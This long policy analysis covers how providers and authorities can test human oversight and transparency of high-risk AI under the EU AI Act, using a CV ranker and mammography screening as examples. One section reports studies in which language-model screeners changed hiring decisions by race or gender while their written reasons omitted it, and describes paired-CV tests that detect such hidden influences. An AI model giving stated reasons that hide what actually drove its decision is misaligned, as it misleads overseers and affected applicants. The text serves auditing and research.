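The best threshold for overriding a recommendation depends on how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong, and accepting a wrong one is as harmful as overriding a correct one. A recruiter should then override only when the evidence she sees is at least 19 times as likely with a wrong recommendation as with a correct one. If half the recommendations are wrong, the evidence only needs to be equally likely in both cases. People who respond sensibly to a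 test full of errors will therefore override more often than they should in their normal work.

### Designing a test with seeded errors

AESIA's forced-error mode lets a deployer test its staff with deliberately inserted errors. A provider can set a pass mark and run the same kind of test before sale. For the CV ranker, this test could have eight steps.

1. State the claim. For example: "Recruiters with at least one year's experience who review 20 recommendations an hour catch at least 60% of the errors and reverse at most 2% of the correct recommendations." The claim should also name the software version. At exactly these rates, and with 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, recruiters would correct 30 and add 19.
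2. Recruit the intended users. The company's own staff know the product too well. If customers are likely to give the job to junior recruiters, the company should test junior recruiters.
3. Establish the right answers. Three experienced recruiters could judge each application against written criteria without seeing the ranking. The test would then use the applications on which they agree.
4. Choose the errors. The best source is mistakes that the ranker made during development, including ones that it supported with a plausible explanation. Invented mistakes, such as recommending a plumber for a post as a surgeon, would be too easy to spot.
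5. Reproduce the working conditions. Recruiters should get the screen, training and instructions that customers will get, and the same time for each file. Article 14 also covers foreseeable misuse, so a second group could do the test with one minute per file instead of three.
6. Fix the pass mark, the number of cases and the method of analysis in a dated document. Someone outside the product team should keep the answers.
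7. Run the test. Participants should know that they are in a study and that the ranker can be wrong, but not how many errors there are or where. Another group could judge the same applications without the ranker, which would show whether its wrong recommendations misled people or the cases were simply hard.
8. Report both rates with their margins of error, and break them down by type of error and experience of the recruiter. If the system fails, the company should change the design and test it again with new cases, because the designers now know the old ones.

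The sixth step addresses a concern raised by Langer and colleagues, who warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if auditors accept a justification the provider worked out afterwards. A provider that has committed to 60% cannot easily argue later that 45% was good enough.

The pass mark should follow from the provider's limit on acceptable risk, such as the share of qualified applicants the system may wrongly exclude. It also depends on what the company expects of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and "synergy", where people and AI together perform better than either alone. A test of the first goal could simulate a breakdown. A test of the third would need to compare recruiters using the ranker with recruiters alone and the ranker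 alone.

### How many errors and how many overseers?

Suppose a provider wants to claim with 95% confidence that its overseers catch at least 95% of errors. If their true detection rate were exactly 95%, they would catch all *n* seeded errors with probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability must be below 5% to support the claim. It is 5.1% with 58 errors and 4.8% with 59, so the test needs 59 seeded errors, and the overseers must catch every one. A test that allows one miss needs 93 errors, and a test that allows two needs 124.

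The published experiments suggest that few groups of overseers would pass such a test, so a lower claim is more realistic. If recruiters catch 72 of 100 seeded errors, the company can claim with the same confidence that they catch at least about 64%.

Estimating the false override rate can take many more cases, because small differences matter. In the earlier example, with a detection rate of 60%, oversight reduces the number of errors only if *F* is below about 3.2%. If recruiters wrongly reverse four of 200 correct recommendations, their measured rate is 2%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 4.5%. With 20 reversals in 1,000, the measured rate is the same but the upper limit is about 2.9%, so only the larger test would support the claim that oversight reduces errors.

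These calculations assume that every result is independent, which is not true of results from the same overseer. A recruiter who does not recognise a foreign diploma will probably miss every error that involves one, and a tired recruiter may miss several errors in a row. Sixty results from six recruiters therefore contain less information than one result from each of 60 recruiters.

Statisticians estimate this loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of results per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose six recruiters each see ten seeded errors and *ρ* is 0.2. The design effect is 2.8, so the 60 results are worth only about 21 independent ones. Even if nobody missed an error, they would support a claim of about 87%, well short of 95%. (The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and a provider would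 have to estimate its own.)

The same problem arises with the test cases. If all the recruiters see the same ten errors, the test provides little evidence of whether they would catch other errors. The company should use many different errors and spread them over many recruiters.

A provider could save time by making every second recommendation wrong, so that 118 files would contain 59 errors, but the test would then probably overstate the detection rate. Frequent errors would keep recruiters alert, as they may have done in the published experiments, whereas Gaube and colleagues note that people find it hard to stay vigilant during long periods of passive monitoring.

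If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a test needs 1,180 files to include 59 errors. At three minutes per file, reviewing them takes 59 hours, or about three hours for each of 20 recruiters, who would each see about three errors. If only 1% were wrong, the test would need 5,900 files and 295 hours. For a very reliable system, the company might have to raise the error rate in the main test and test a smaller group at the realistic rate to see how far detection falls. Even then, a three-hour test cannot reproduce a year of working with a system that is almost always right, so the company would still have to check oversight in live use.

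### An assurance case for Article 14(4)

Measuring how often recruiters notice errors and testing the stop function each provide evidence about only part of human oversight. An assurance case can bring such evidence together in a structured argument that a system meets a stated claim, with evidence for each step. The CV company's main claim could be that recruiters can effectively oversee a particular version of the ranker if they use it as the instructions describe. A separate supporting claim would cover each of the five abilities in Article 14(4).

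| Part of Article 14(4) | Controls | Tests | What could undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the system | Instructions that list known weaknesses; training records; alerts about unusual results | Detection rate for errors caused by those weaknesses; share of recruiters who notice a simulated malfunction | A new type of error |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Training; a screen that shows the CV before the ranking | Accuracy on the same cases with and without a wrong recommendation | Less careful checking after months with few errors |
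| (c) Interpret the output | Definitions of scores on the screen | Questions about what particular scores mean | A change to how the ranker calculates scores |
| (d) Disregard or override the output | An override function; logs; instructions to give recruiters authority | Share of detected errors that recruiters correct; false override rate | An employer that requires a manager's signature |
| (e) Stop the system | A stop function and a written procedure | A timed drill, with a check that no more rejections go out | Another program that keeps sending rejection emails |

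For point (d), the company might show that the override button works, that recruiters notice 60% of errors, and that they correct 90% of those. Recruiters would then correct 54% of all errors, and the company would need to use that figure, not 60%, to calculate whether oversight helps. The company would also have to show that its instructions tell employers to let recruiters override without a manager's approval. If an employer ignores this instruction, the test result no longer supports the claim for that workplace.

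Engineering tools can supply some of the evidence. *Human Oversight*, an AAI Institute guide for engineers, links automated explanations to points (c) and (d), and monitoring of a model's performance to points (a) and (e). It links no tool to point (b), on automation bias. The guide also notes that such tools mainly collect measurements and supporting information, which people still have to interpret and act on. Evidence on point (b) must therefore come largely from tests with people.

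Gaube and colleagues' template could help a company prepare its assurance case. It documents the task, the people and technology involved, and how overseers monitor the system and intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it revealed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Testing each recruiter alone would have missed this, so the company should test the arrangement that employers will use.

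An assurance case makes it easier for a notified body or a market surveillance authority to find the weakest step in the argument. But a skilled writer can build a convincing argument on poor evidence, so the provider should write down its claims before the test and ask someone independent to try to refute them. Under internal control, the provider doesn't have to do either.

### Cost

The most immediate objection is the staff time required. In the example, recruiters spend 59 hours on the test. If three experts also judge all 1,180 applications, each spending three minutes per application, that adds 177 hours. The total of 236 hours is about six weeks of full-time work for one person, not including the time to design the test and analyse the results. It would be higher if the experts disagreed on many applications and the company had to replace those applications.

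A company that sells the ranker to hundreds of employers could probably afford this. For a start-up with one product, it could be a serious burden, and the same number of radiologists' hours would cost much more. But Article 14 ties oversight measures to the system's risks, so it is reasonable to expect less testing where errors do little harm. An authority or industry association could also maintain a shared set of applications with agreed answers. It would have to keep the set secret and renew it regularly, or providers would train their systems on it.

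Repeating the test would add to the cost, but not every update requires it. A faster server, for example, does not change what recruiters see. A new model may make different errors, and a new interface may make errors harder or easier to notice, so the company should repeat at least part of the test after either change.

### Missing ground truth

Another objection is that some test cases have no agreed answer. Three recruiters may reasonably disagree about whether an applicant deserves an interview. If a company removes such applications from the test, mostly easier ones will remain, and the measured detection rate will be higher than in real work. The company could instead include the disputed applications and report them separately, for example by showing how often recruiters adopt the ranker's view. This would not give a detection rate, but it would show how strongly the ranker influences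 decisions when there is no agreed answer.

Fairness is harder to test. Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that applying signal detection theory to unfair outputs requires first choosing a standard of fairness. The company can choose one and record it before the test, but the result will convince only people who accept that standard, and a court may not accept it.

If the ranker systematically places women slightly too low, each ranking may still look defensible on its own. Gaube and colleagues assign group fairness monitoring to people who examine many decisions over time. The company could test these people separately by showing them the results of 20 recruitment rounds, some from a deliberately biased version of the ranker, and asking which rounds were biased. Each round would count as only one case, so a precise result would require far more than 20 rounds.

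### Dependence on the deployer's staff

The provider also has no control over who will oversee the system after the sale. It may test the system with motivated recruiters who have three minutes for each file, but an employer may then give the work to temporary staff who have 40 seconds. Good design cannot fully compensate for this. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing a system badly, although a motivating and satisfying job could make good intentions more likely. Unlike most participants in an experiment, a recruiter whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly may have a reason to want the system's errors to get through.

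This is a good reason to limit the claim, but the test is still worth running. Article 14 requires a provider to supply a system that people can effectively oversee, and the provider can show that people are able to do so under stated conditions. By testing several levels of experience and workload, it can also find out where oversight fails. If recruiters catch 65% of errors at three minutes per file and 30% at one minute, the instructions for use should include both figures. An employer that then allowed only 40 seconds per file could hardly claim that it did not know the risk.

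Before using the ranker on real applicants, the employer could also run the same test with its own recruiters. If they did much worse than the provider's participants, the employer would know that it had to change the staffing, the training or the time allowed for each file.

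## How can transparency be checked?

Detection rates in the instructions for use help an employer only if the figures hold for its own applicants and its recruiters understand what to do with them. A test of transparency therefore has to find out what particular readers can do with the information they receive. The Act gives information to three groups:

| Reader | Information | What a test should show |
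|---|---|---|
| Deployers and their overseers | Instructions for use and any explanations of the output (Article 13) | They know when to rely on the system and when not to |
| Affected persons | Notice that a high-risk system is in use (Article 26(11)) and, on request, an explanation of the decision (Article 86) | They understand the decision well enough to contest it |
| Authorities and notified bodies | Technical documentation | They can trace and repeat the provider's results |

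Existing checks rarely go this far. Buscemi and colleagues list eight methods for verifying transparency, including standard fact sheets about the model, notices telling people they are dealing with AI, and plain language. They label two of the eight as tests, and both check whether the system offers a recognised explanation tool. A system that ranks CVs could pass all eight checks even if its explanations were misleading.

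### Testing the instructions for use

Article 13 requires instructions that are complete, correct and comprehensible, and each of these words suggests a check. For completeness, an assessor compares the instructions with the list in Article 13(3). Suppose the CV ranker's instructions contain this passage:

> The system ranks applicants with an accuracy of 92%. Accuracy may vary with the type of vacancy and the content of the application. Recruiters should review the results carefully and use their professional judgement.

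The assessor could tick the items on accuracy, the circumstances that affect it, and oversight, but a recruiter cannot tell from the passage what the 92% measures, which vacancies cause problems or what a careful review involves.

To check whether the instructions are correct, an employer can try to reproduce the declared accuracy on its own kind of cases. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, a system's performance means its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a good result on other kinds of vacancy is weak evidence. The employer cannot even start with the passage above, because it does not define accuracy. A better version would be:

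> We tested version 4.2 on 2,000 applications for office jobs. Its advice to interview or reject matched the joint decision of three experienced recruiters in 92% of cases. For the 300 applicants with a diploma from outside the EU, it matched in only 74%, and most errors were wrongful rejections. For these applicants, read the CV and decide before you look at the ranking. We have not tested the system on vacancies for manual work, so do not use it for them.

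Suppose the employer repeats this test on 200 of its own past applications, and the ranker matches its panel in 170 cases, or 85%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 89%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap from the provider's 92%. The test results in the instructions may explain it. If the ranker scored 74% on the 300 applications with foreign diplomas and 92% overall, it must have scored about 95% on the other 1,700. An employer whose applications are half from people with foreign diplomas should then expect roughly 85%. The provider's figures would be correct, but the 92% would not describe this employer's applicants. If hardly any of its applicants had foreign diplomas, the employer would have good reason to question the provider's figures.

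The strongest check is a comprehension test. Recruiters like those who will use the ranker read the instructions, then say whether they would rely on the ranking in each of perhaps twelve short cases, and why. Six cases fall under a limitation in the instructions, such as an accountant with a Brazilian degree or a vacancy for a warehouse worker. The other six do not, so that a recruiter who always distrusts the ranker cannot get full marks. Recruiters who had read the first passage would have to guess. The second passage contains the information they need, and it passes this check too if enough recruiters answer correctly.

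The test takes ten hours of staff time for 20 recruiters at half an hour each, far less than a test with seeded errors. It also measures less, because recruiters who know about a limitation may still follow the ranking.

### Accurate explanations that mislead

Many systems also explain individual outputs. An explanation has fidelity if it reflects what the model computed, and it is useful if it helps people catch errors. It can have one property without the other. For example, a printout of every number in the model would have perfect fidelity, but a recruiter couldn't use it to catch errors.

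*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) shows how people can misread even a correct explanation. In one example, a bank turns down a 32-year-old applicant and tells her that she would have got the loan with $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She gets a pay rise, saves for two years and applies again. She has assumed that a larger balance would also be enough, and that the bank's statement still holds when she is older and earns more. She may also assume that it applies to people like her. With a complex model, all three assumptions can be false even though the statement was true.

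The paper proves that a counterfactual of this kind reveals nothing reliable about the model's behaviour unless it holds over some range around either the suggested profile or the applicant's own. It also cites earlier work which found that people understand counterfactuals more easily when they are given as ranges.

SHAP, a widely used explanation method, carries a similar risk. It splits a score into a baseline and a contribution from each characteristic:

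score = baseline + contribution of age + contribution of blood pressure + …

In a heart-disease example, the contribution of age is larger for older patients, so a doctor might conclude that the predicted risk rises with age. For one patient, however, raising only her age lowers the predicted risk. The contributions of her other characteristics also depend on her age, and a plot of the age contributions does not show how those other contributions change.

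This problem does not arise in an additive model, where each characteristic adds its own amount to the score regardless of the others. The CV company could therefore choose an additive score and give recruiters explanations they can take at face value, though the score might be less accurate.

For other models, Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards that state which conclusions are safe to draw. From a card based on German credit data, a rejected applicant learns that she needs savings of at least 100 marks, that this advice no longer holds if she opens a checking account, and that changing jobs could alter the result. The provider has to work out these limits, so the applicant does not have to guess them. Günther and colleagues think the cards could help providers meet Article 13. Their evidence consists of proofs and worked examples, so a provider should still test whether people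 understand the cards.

### A fidelity test, step by step

A CV ranker built on a language model can write a paragraph of reasons for each recommendation. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) developed a test of whether such reasons include the factors that change the decision. The test needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The figures below are illustrative.

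1. Choose an attribute that might matter, such as gender. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model propose attributes after reading a sample of the applications.
2. Make two versions of each CV that differ only in this attribute, for example by changing "Neil" to "Neila" and adjusting the pronouns. Discard pairs that differ in some other way.
3. Run both versions and record the decisions and the reasons.
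4. Count the pairs in which the decision changes. If gender has no influence, changes should favour men and women about equally often. Suppose that among 1,000 pairs, 55 changes favour the woman and 25 the man. Women then have an interview rate three percentage points higher. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, gives (55 − 25)² / (55 + 25) = 11.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.0008 if gender has no influence.
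5. Correct for the number of attributes, because someone who tests enough of them will find an effect by chance. With 50 attributes, the usual limit of 0.05 becomes 0.05 / 50 = 0.001, and the result for gender is still significant.
6. Read the reasons for the 80 pairs in which the decision changed. If the model cites gender as a reason in no more than 30% of them, count gender as a hidden influence.

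Arcuschin and colleagues checked the method by planting 40 hidden biases in a model, and the method found 34 of them. It can find only influences that someone has thought to test, so a test that finds none does not prove that the reasons are complete. An influence it does find is not necessarily unlawful or unfair, and the company has to judge that separately.

For the mammography reader, an assessor could instead blank out the region that the software marked and, separately, a region of the same size elsewhere in the breast. If blanking out the marked region lowers the score no more than blanking out the other region, the mark probably does not show what determined the score.

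### What language models leave out of their reasons

Arcuschin and colleagues ran their test on seven language models, using 1,336 pairings of a CV with a job description. They found a hidden influence of gender in five models, always in favour of women, and a hidden influence of race in five, always in favour of applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people. The effects were mostly three to five percentage points. A recruiter would hardly notice a difference this small in individual files, but it could affect thousands of applicants to a large employer.

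Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger differences in interview rates, of up to 12%, when they added realistic details such as a company's name and culture. The models had explicit instructions not to discriminate. One of them, Claude 4 Sonnet, changed its decision on 63 CVs depending on the applicant's apparent race or gender, but its stated reasoning never mentioned either.

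GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related attribute in 6% of its responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. A model that mentions the attribute often is not necessarily fair, since Grok sometimes cited an applicant's background as a point in her favour.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) uses another test, which removes a step from the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. With general-purpose models, the answer changed in fewer than 18% of cases. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, it changed in 74% to 88% of cases on five of six tasks, but in only 24% on medical questions. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model didn't use the step, because another step may contain the same information. Still, the result for medical questions suggests that fidelity on one task may not carry over to another.

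The CV company also cannot solve the problem just by buying a reasoning model. Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model with a conventionally trained counterpart on loan decisions and found the same number of hidden influences in both. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, as in a hard calculation, than in CV screening, where a plausible justification is easy to produce. Newer models may do better or worse than the ones studied, so a provider has to test the version it sells.

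A provider can still offer stated reasons as an Article 13 measure, but it should not describe them as the basis of the ranking unless it has evidence that they are. Otherwise its instructions would be incorrect. The reasons can direct a recruiter to facts she can check, such as twelve years' experience in accounting. The instructions should add that other factors may have influenced the ranking, and report which ones the provider tested and the results. They should also warn recruiters not to treat the absence of gender from the stated reasons as evidence that it played no part.

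The company could also change the system so that the language model only extracts qualifications and experience from each CV, and an additive formula calculates the score from them. The explanation of the formula would then be exact, though the company would still have to test the extraction with paired CVs. Karvonen and Marks reduced the influence of race and gender directly, by altering how four open models represent them internally, and the remaining differences were always below 2.5%. A provider that rents access to another company's model usually cannot alter the model's internal representations.

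### Whether explanations help overseers

An explanation that accurately reflects the model may still not help recruiters catch the model's errors. The company can check this by running its seeded-error test with two groups of recruiters and showing explanations to only one group. The wrong recommendations should come with the explanations the ranker actually gives for them, because the main danger is a persuasive explanation for a bad recommendation.

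In the earlier example of 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, explanations might lead recruiters to catch 50% of errors instead of 60% and reverse 2% of correct recommendations instead of 4%. They would then leave 25 errors and add 19, a total of 44 instead of 58. The overall result would be better, but recruiters would let five more wrong recommendations through. Their sensitivity would hardly change (2.05 instead of 2.0), and they would mainly become more willing to agree with the ranker. A company whose main concern is wrongful rejections might leave the explanations out.

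The experiments on oversight give little reason to assume that explanations help. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment, the biased system led professionals to discriminate even when they saw explanations. All the professionals who saw grades also saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show how, if at all, the explanations affected the discrimination. The benchmark figure and traffic light that improved physicians' scores indicated how reliable the advice was but gave no reasons for it. This is a reason to tell overseers when a system tends to be wrong, as the better version of the CV ranker's instructions does.

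### What affected persons can demand

Job applicants do not receive the instructions for use, but Article 26(11) requires the employer to tell them that it uses the ranker. An authority could check this by submitting a test application, and by asking real applicants whether they noticed the information and how they understood it.

Article 86 goes further by letting a person affected by a decision demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this right will have practical effect only once the duties for Annex III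 systems apply. A patient whose mammogram the software has read cannot use the right, because the software is high-risk through Annex I, not Annex III.

The employer owes this explanation but may depend on the provider for part of it. If the provider's instructions do not cover which characteristics affect the ranking, a recruiter can explain her own reasons but hardly how the system ranked the applicant. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, argues that methods for generating explanations are inadequate in that field and that the law needs a broader concept of explanation. This seems right for recruitment too, since an applicant who is told how much each characteristic contributed to her score still does not know whether the employer had good grounds to reject her.

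No court has interpreted Article 86 yet. The best available guide is a Court of Justice of the European Union judgment on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Viennese court that referred the case, the score the company sent her indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that had led to the refusal.

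The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the real assessment differed from the one the company had sent her, the company had to explain the difference.

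The words "actually applied" effectively require fidelity. An employer that passes on a language model's stated reasons therefore takes a legal risk if paired CVs show that other factors change the decision. The Court's suggestion about different data involves a counterfactual, which can mislead in the ways Günther and colleagues describe. An applicant might spend two years gaining the experience she supposedly lacked, then find that the company has updated the model. The employer should therefore state how long the advice holds and what could invalidate it.

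The judgment concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Under *SCHUFA*, these include credit scores on which a third party "draws strongly", as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* puts it, so they could also include a ranking that recruiters nearly always follow. Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can also help an applicant whose CV a recruiter did consider. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

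### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it did not have to disclose more because of a trade secret, and an Austrian law generally excluded access in such cases. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers information secret must submit it to the data-protection authority or court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

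Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A competitor could copy the ranker's formula, and applicants who knew it could fill their CVs with the right keywords. The evidence needed to verify one person's score may also contain other people's data. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it had assigned to each factor, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after the customer's. The Court did not adopt these demands.

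But the same case shows why a company's own account is not enough. The customer could discover the contradiction only because she knew the operator had refused her. A rejected job applicant who receives a plausible but false explanation has nothing to compare it with. It therefore makes sense to give the applicant a short explanation and let an independent body check it against the system. However, the procedure is slow, and few applicants would spend years on a case over one missed interview. In this case, an Austrian court found an infringement in October 2019, and the Court of Justice did not rule until February 2025.

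A company's wish to keep its model secret is a weaker reason to refuse testing than to refuse disclosure. An authority can run paired CVs through the ranker without seeing its formula or training data. The company may fear that someone could reconstruct the model from thousands of results, but the authority can keep those results confidential.

### Checking the technical documentation

Authorities can see more than deployers or applicants, so they can test whether the technical documentation supports what the company tells everyone else. An inspector could pick one figure from the instructions, such as the 74% for foreign diplomas, and ask for the signed test report, the 300 applications and version 4.2 of the ranker. She could then have someone outside the company repeat the test using only the documentation. If that person needs help from the designers, the documentation is incomplete.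 If the result is 65%, the instructions are probably wrong as well.

The inspector could also compare the company's accounts of the same decision. Suppose the documentation lists six characteristics that determine a score, the recruiter's screen shows three, and the employer's letter to the applicant mentions only her lack of experience. A shorter account is legitimate, since an applicant needs less detail than an engineer. But the letter gives the wrong reason if changing her experience on a copy of the CV doesn't affect the recommendation, while changing the country of her diploma reverses it.

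## What can be borrowed from the way clinicians review their work?

Clinicians check one another by repeating a decision to see whether it comes out the same, as an inspector could do with a copy of a CV. Four of their practices could help to verify human oversight.

| Practice | What happens | What it could show about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Usability validation | Intended users carry out safety-related tasks on the finished device | Whether they can find, read and operate the controls |
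| Reader study | Clinicians read the same cases with and without the system | Whether the system improves or worsens their decisions |
| Double reading with arbitration | Two people judge each case, and others settle disagreements | Whether the second person catches what the first missed |
| Peer review of past cases | Colleagues re-examine earlier decisions | How many errors got through, and why |

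### Usability validation

Medical device makers test their products with users under the standard IEC 62366-1. Under its consolidated text, IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), the manufacturer first describes who will use the device and identifies the features that could lead them into errors. The manufacturer then works out which errors could hurt someone, tries out early designs, and evaluates the finished interface in selected scenarios. According to *Summative evaluation*, a guide by the consultancy Johner Institute, the manufacturer can include every safety-related scenario or choose scenarios by the severity of the possible harm.

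The US FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines a "critical task" as one that could cause serious harm, including compromised medical care, if the user does it wrongly or not at all. The 2016 text prioritizes severity over probability because use errors are hard to predict, and many are found only by watching people use the device. The FDA published a new version of this guidance in August 2026.

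*Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* (Kim and Jang, 2026) describes a test of software that scores intensive-care patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of cardiac arrest. Twenty-two nurses had 15 minutes of training, waited ten minutes and then carried out 18 tasks in a simulated nurses' station. The target was a success rate of at least 70%. In the three critical tasks, 73% of the nurses correctly confirmed how severe an alarm was, 91% checked the patient's breathing and heart rate, and all of them paused an alarm. Only 45% managed to set the severity limit for the score, because the button was hard to see.

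The test found a real design fault, and small tests are good at finding them. If a problem affects one nurse in ten, a group of 22 has a 90% chance of encountering it at least once (1 − 0.9²²). Measuring a success rate takes more people. The 73% represents 16 of the 22 nurses, and with so few the true rate could be from about 50% to 89%, so although these nurses met the target, the test gives little assurance that others would. Whoever draws up the list of critical tasks also has a large influence on the result. This list left out setting the limit, although a nurse who gets it wrong might miss a warning.

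The tasks tested whether nurses could operate the software, not whether they would notice a wrong score. An earlier edition of the standard, IEC's *Medical devices* (2007), excluded clinical decision-making. The current scope no longer states this exclusion, but the process still centres on the user interface. A manufacturer could still make "notice and reject an implausible result" a critical task and test it with seeded errors. The FDA's definition of a critical task seems broad enough to include this, since a radiologist who accepts a false all-clear has compromised the patient's care.

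Two features of the standard would need care outside medicine. A manufacturer that follows the process may presume that the device's usability is acceptable for safety unless there is objective evidence to the contrary, such as experience after sale. The process also does not cover assessing or reducing the risks of "abnormal use", which includes deliberate disregard of safety information when the manufacturer has no further reasonable way to prevent it through the interface. Article 14, however, covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Recruiters who skip the CVs are ordinary users, but a provider of a CV ranker that borrowed the standard could be tempted to classify them as abnormal users.

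### Reader studies

A reader study tests whether clinicians decide better with the system than without it. In one from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, radiologists read mammograms from 500 women over six weeks without AI. After a month's break, long enough to forget most of the images, they read the same mammograms in a different order with AI. They did not know that the set contained an unusually high share of cancers.

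In this design, the same readers judge the same cases first without AI and then with it, so differences in skill or case difficulty cannot explain the result. But any improvement from practice looks like a benefit of the software. Having half the readers start with AI would remove that problem.

In a similar study, *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, six radiologists read all cases twice, two weeks apart. With AI they became somewhat better at ranking suspicious lesions above harmless ones and needed less time, but the accuracy of their diagnoses did not change significantly. A hospital that wanted fewer wrong diagnoses would have to ask about accuracy specifically, because a manufacturer could truthfully advertise the gains in ranking and speed without mentioning it.

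Even overall accuracy is too coarse a measure for assessing oversight. Suppose a radiologist reads 500 cases, first alone and then with the software. With the software, she corrects 30 of her errors but misreads 25 cases that she had originally got right. Her accuracy rises by one percentage point, but that figure doesn't show that the software made her reading worse for 25 patients. A study meant to support Article 14 should report both the number of errors corrected and the number introduced.

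The CV company could run this kind of study with very few changes. Recruiters would judge the same 200 applications twice, a month apart, once with the ranking and once without it. The company would first need agreed answers for those applications, as in the seeded-error test.

### From first use to a randomised trial

Reader studies take place away from patients. DECIDE-AI, a guideline that Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, covers the next stage, when clinicians first use an AI system on a small scale in real care. It lists 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones that researchers should report. These include how users became familiar with the system, whether they used it as intended, what errors occurred, when and why users disagreed with it, and how their performance changed with practice.

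DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline and sets no pass mark, so a study can follow it perfectly and still find that oversight fails. Such a study would still improve on AESIA's list of documents, which doesn't require any results. An employer could use the same DECIDE-AI items for its first month with a CV ranker. A record of when and why recruiters disagreed with the ranking would be particularly useful, because the interface is still easy to change during that month.

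Large trials come last. MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in mammography screening, randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The software also supported the radiologists in detecting cancers.

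*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis found 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* adds that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them helped the patients.

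The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's aim of showing that AI support was at most 20% worse. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count, but the confidence interval also includes an increase of up to 18%.

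Screening found 80.5% of all cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference in sensitivity. Specificity (the share of women without cancer who got a clear result) was 98.5% in both. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports that screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while another 82 and 93, respectively, appeared later as interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338 / 431, or 78.4%, so most of the gain comes from additional cancers found at screening.

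MASAI is the best evidence here that people and AI can work well together under real conditions. But it compared two whole workflows, so it cannot show how often radiologists corrected the software. If results got worse after an update, a hospital could not tell from such a comparison whether to investigate the software or the radiologists using it.

Updates also matter because the software's score determines how many people read each case. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, which gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening in Norwegian data. Version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. In MASAI's workflow, those extra cancers would have had two readers instead of one. This update looks like an improvement, but another could lower the scores of some cancers and leave them with one reader. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*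 lists further limits of the trial: one country, one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. A £10 million English trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Double reading with arbitration

MASAI's control group received double reading, which many European programmes already offer. In Germany, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may then decide. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that, even with double reading, the German programme found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016.

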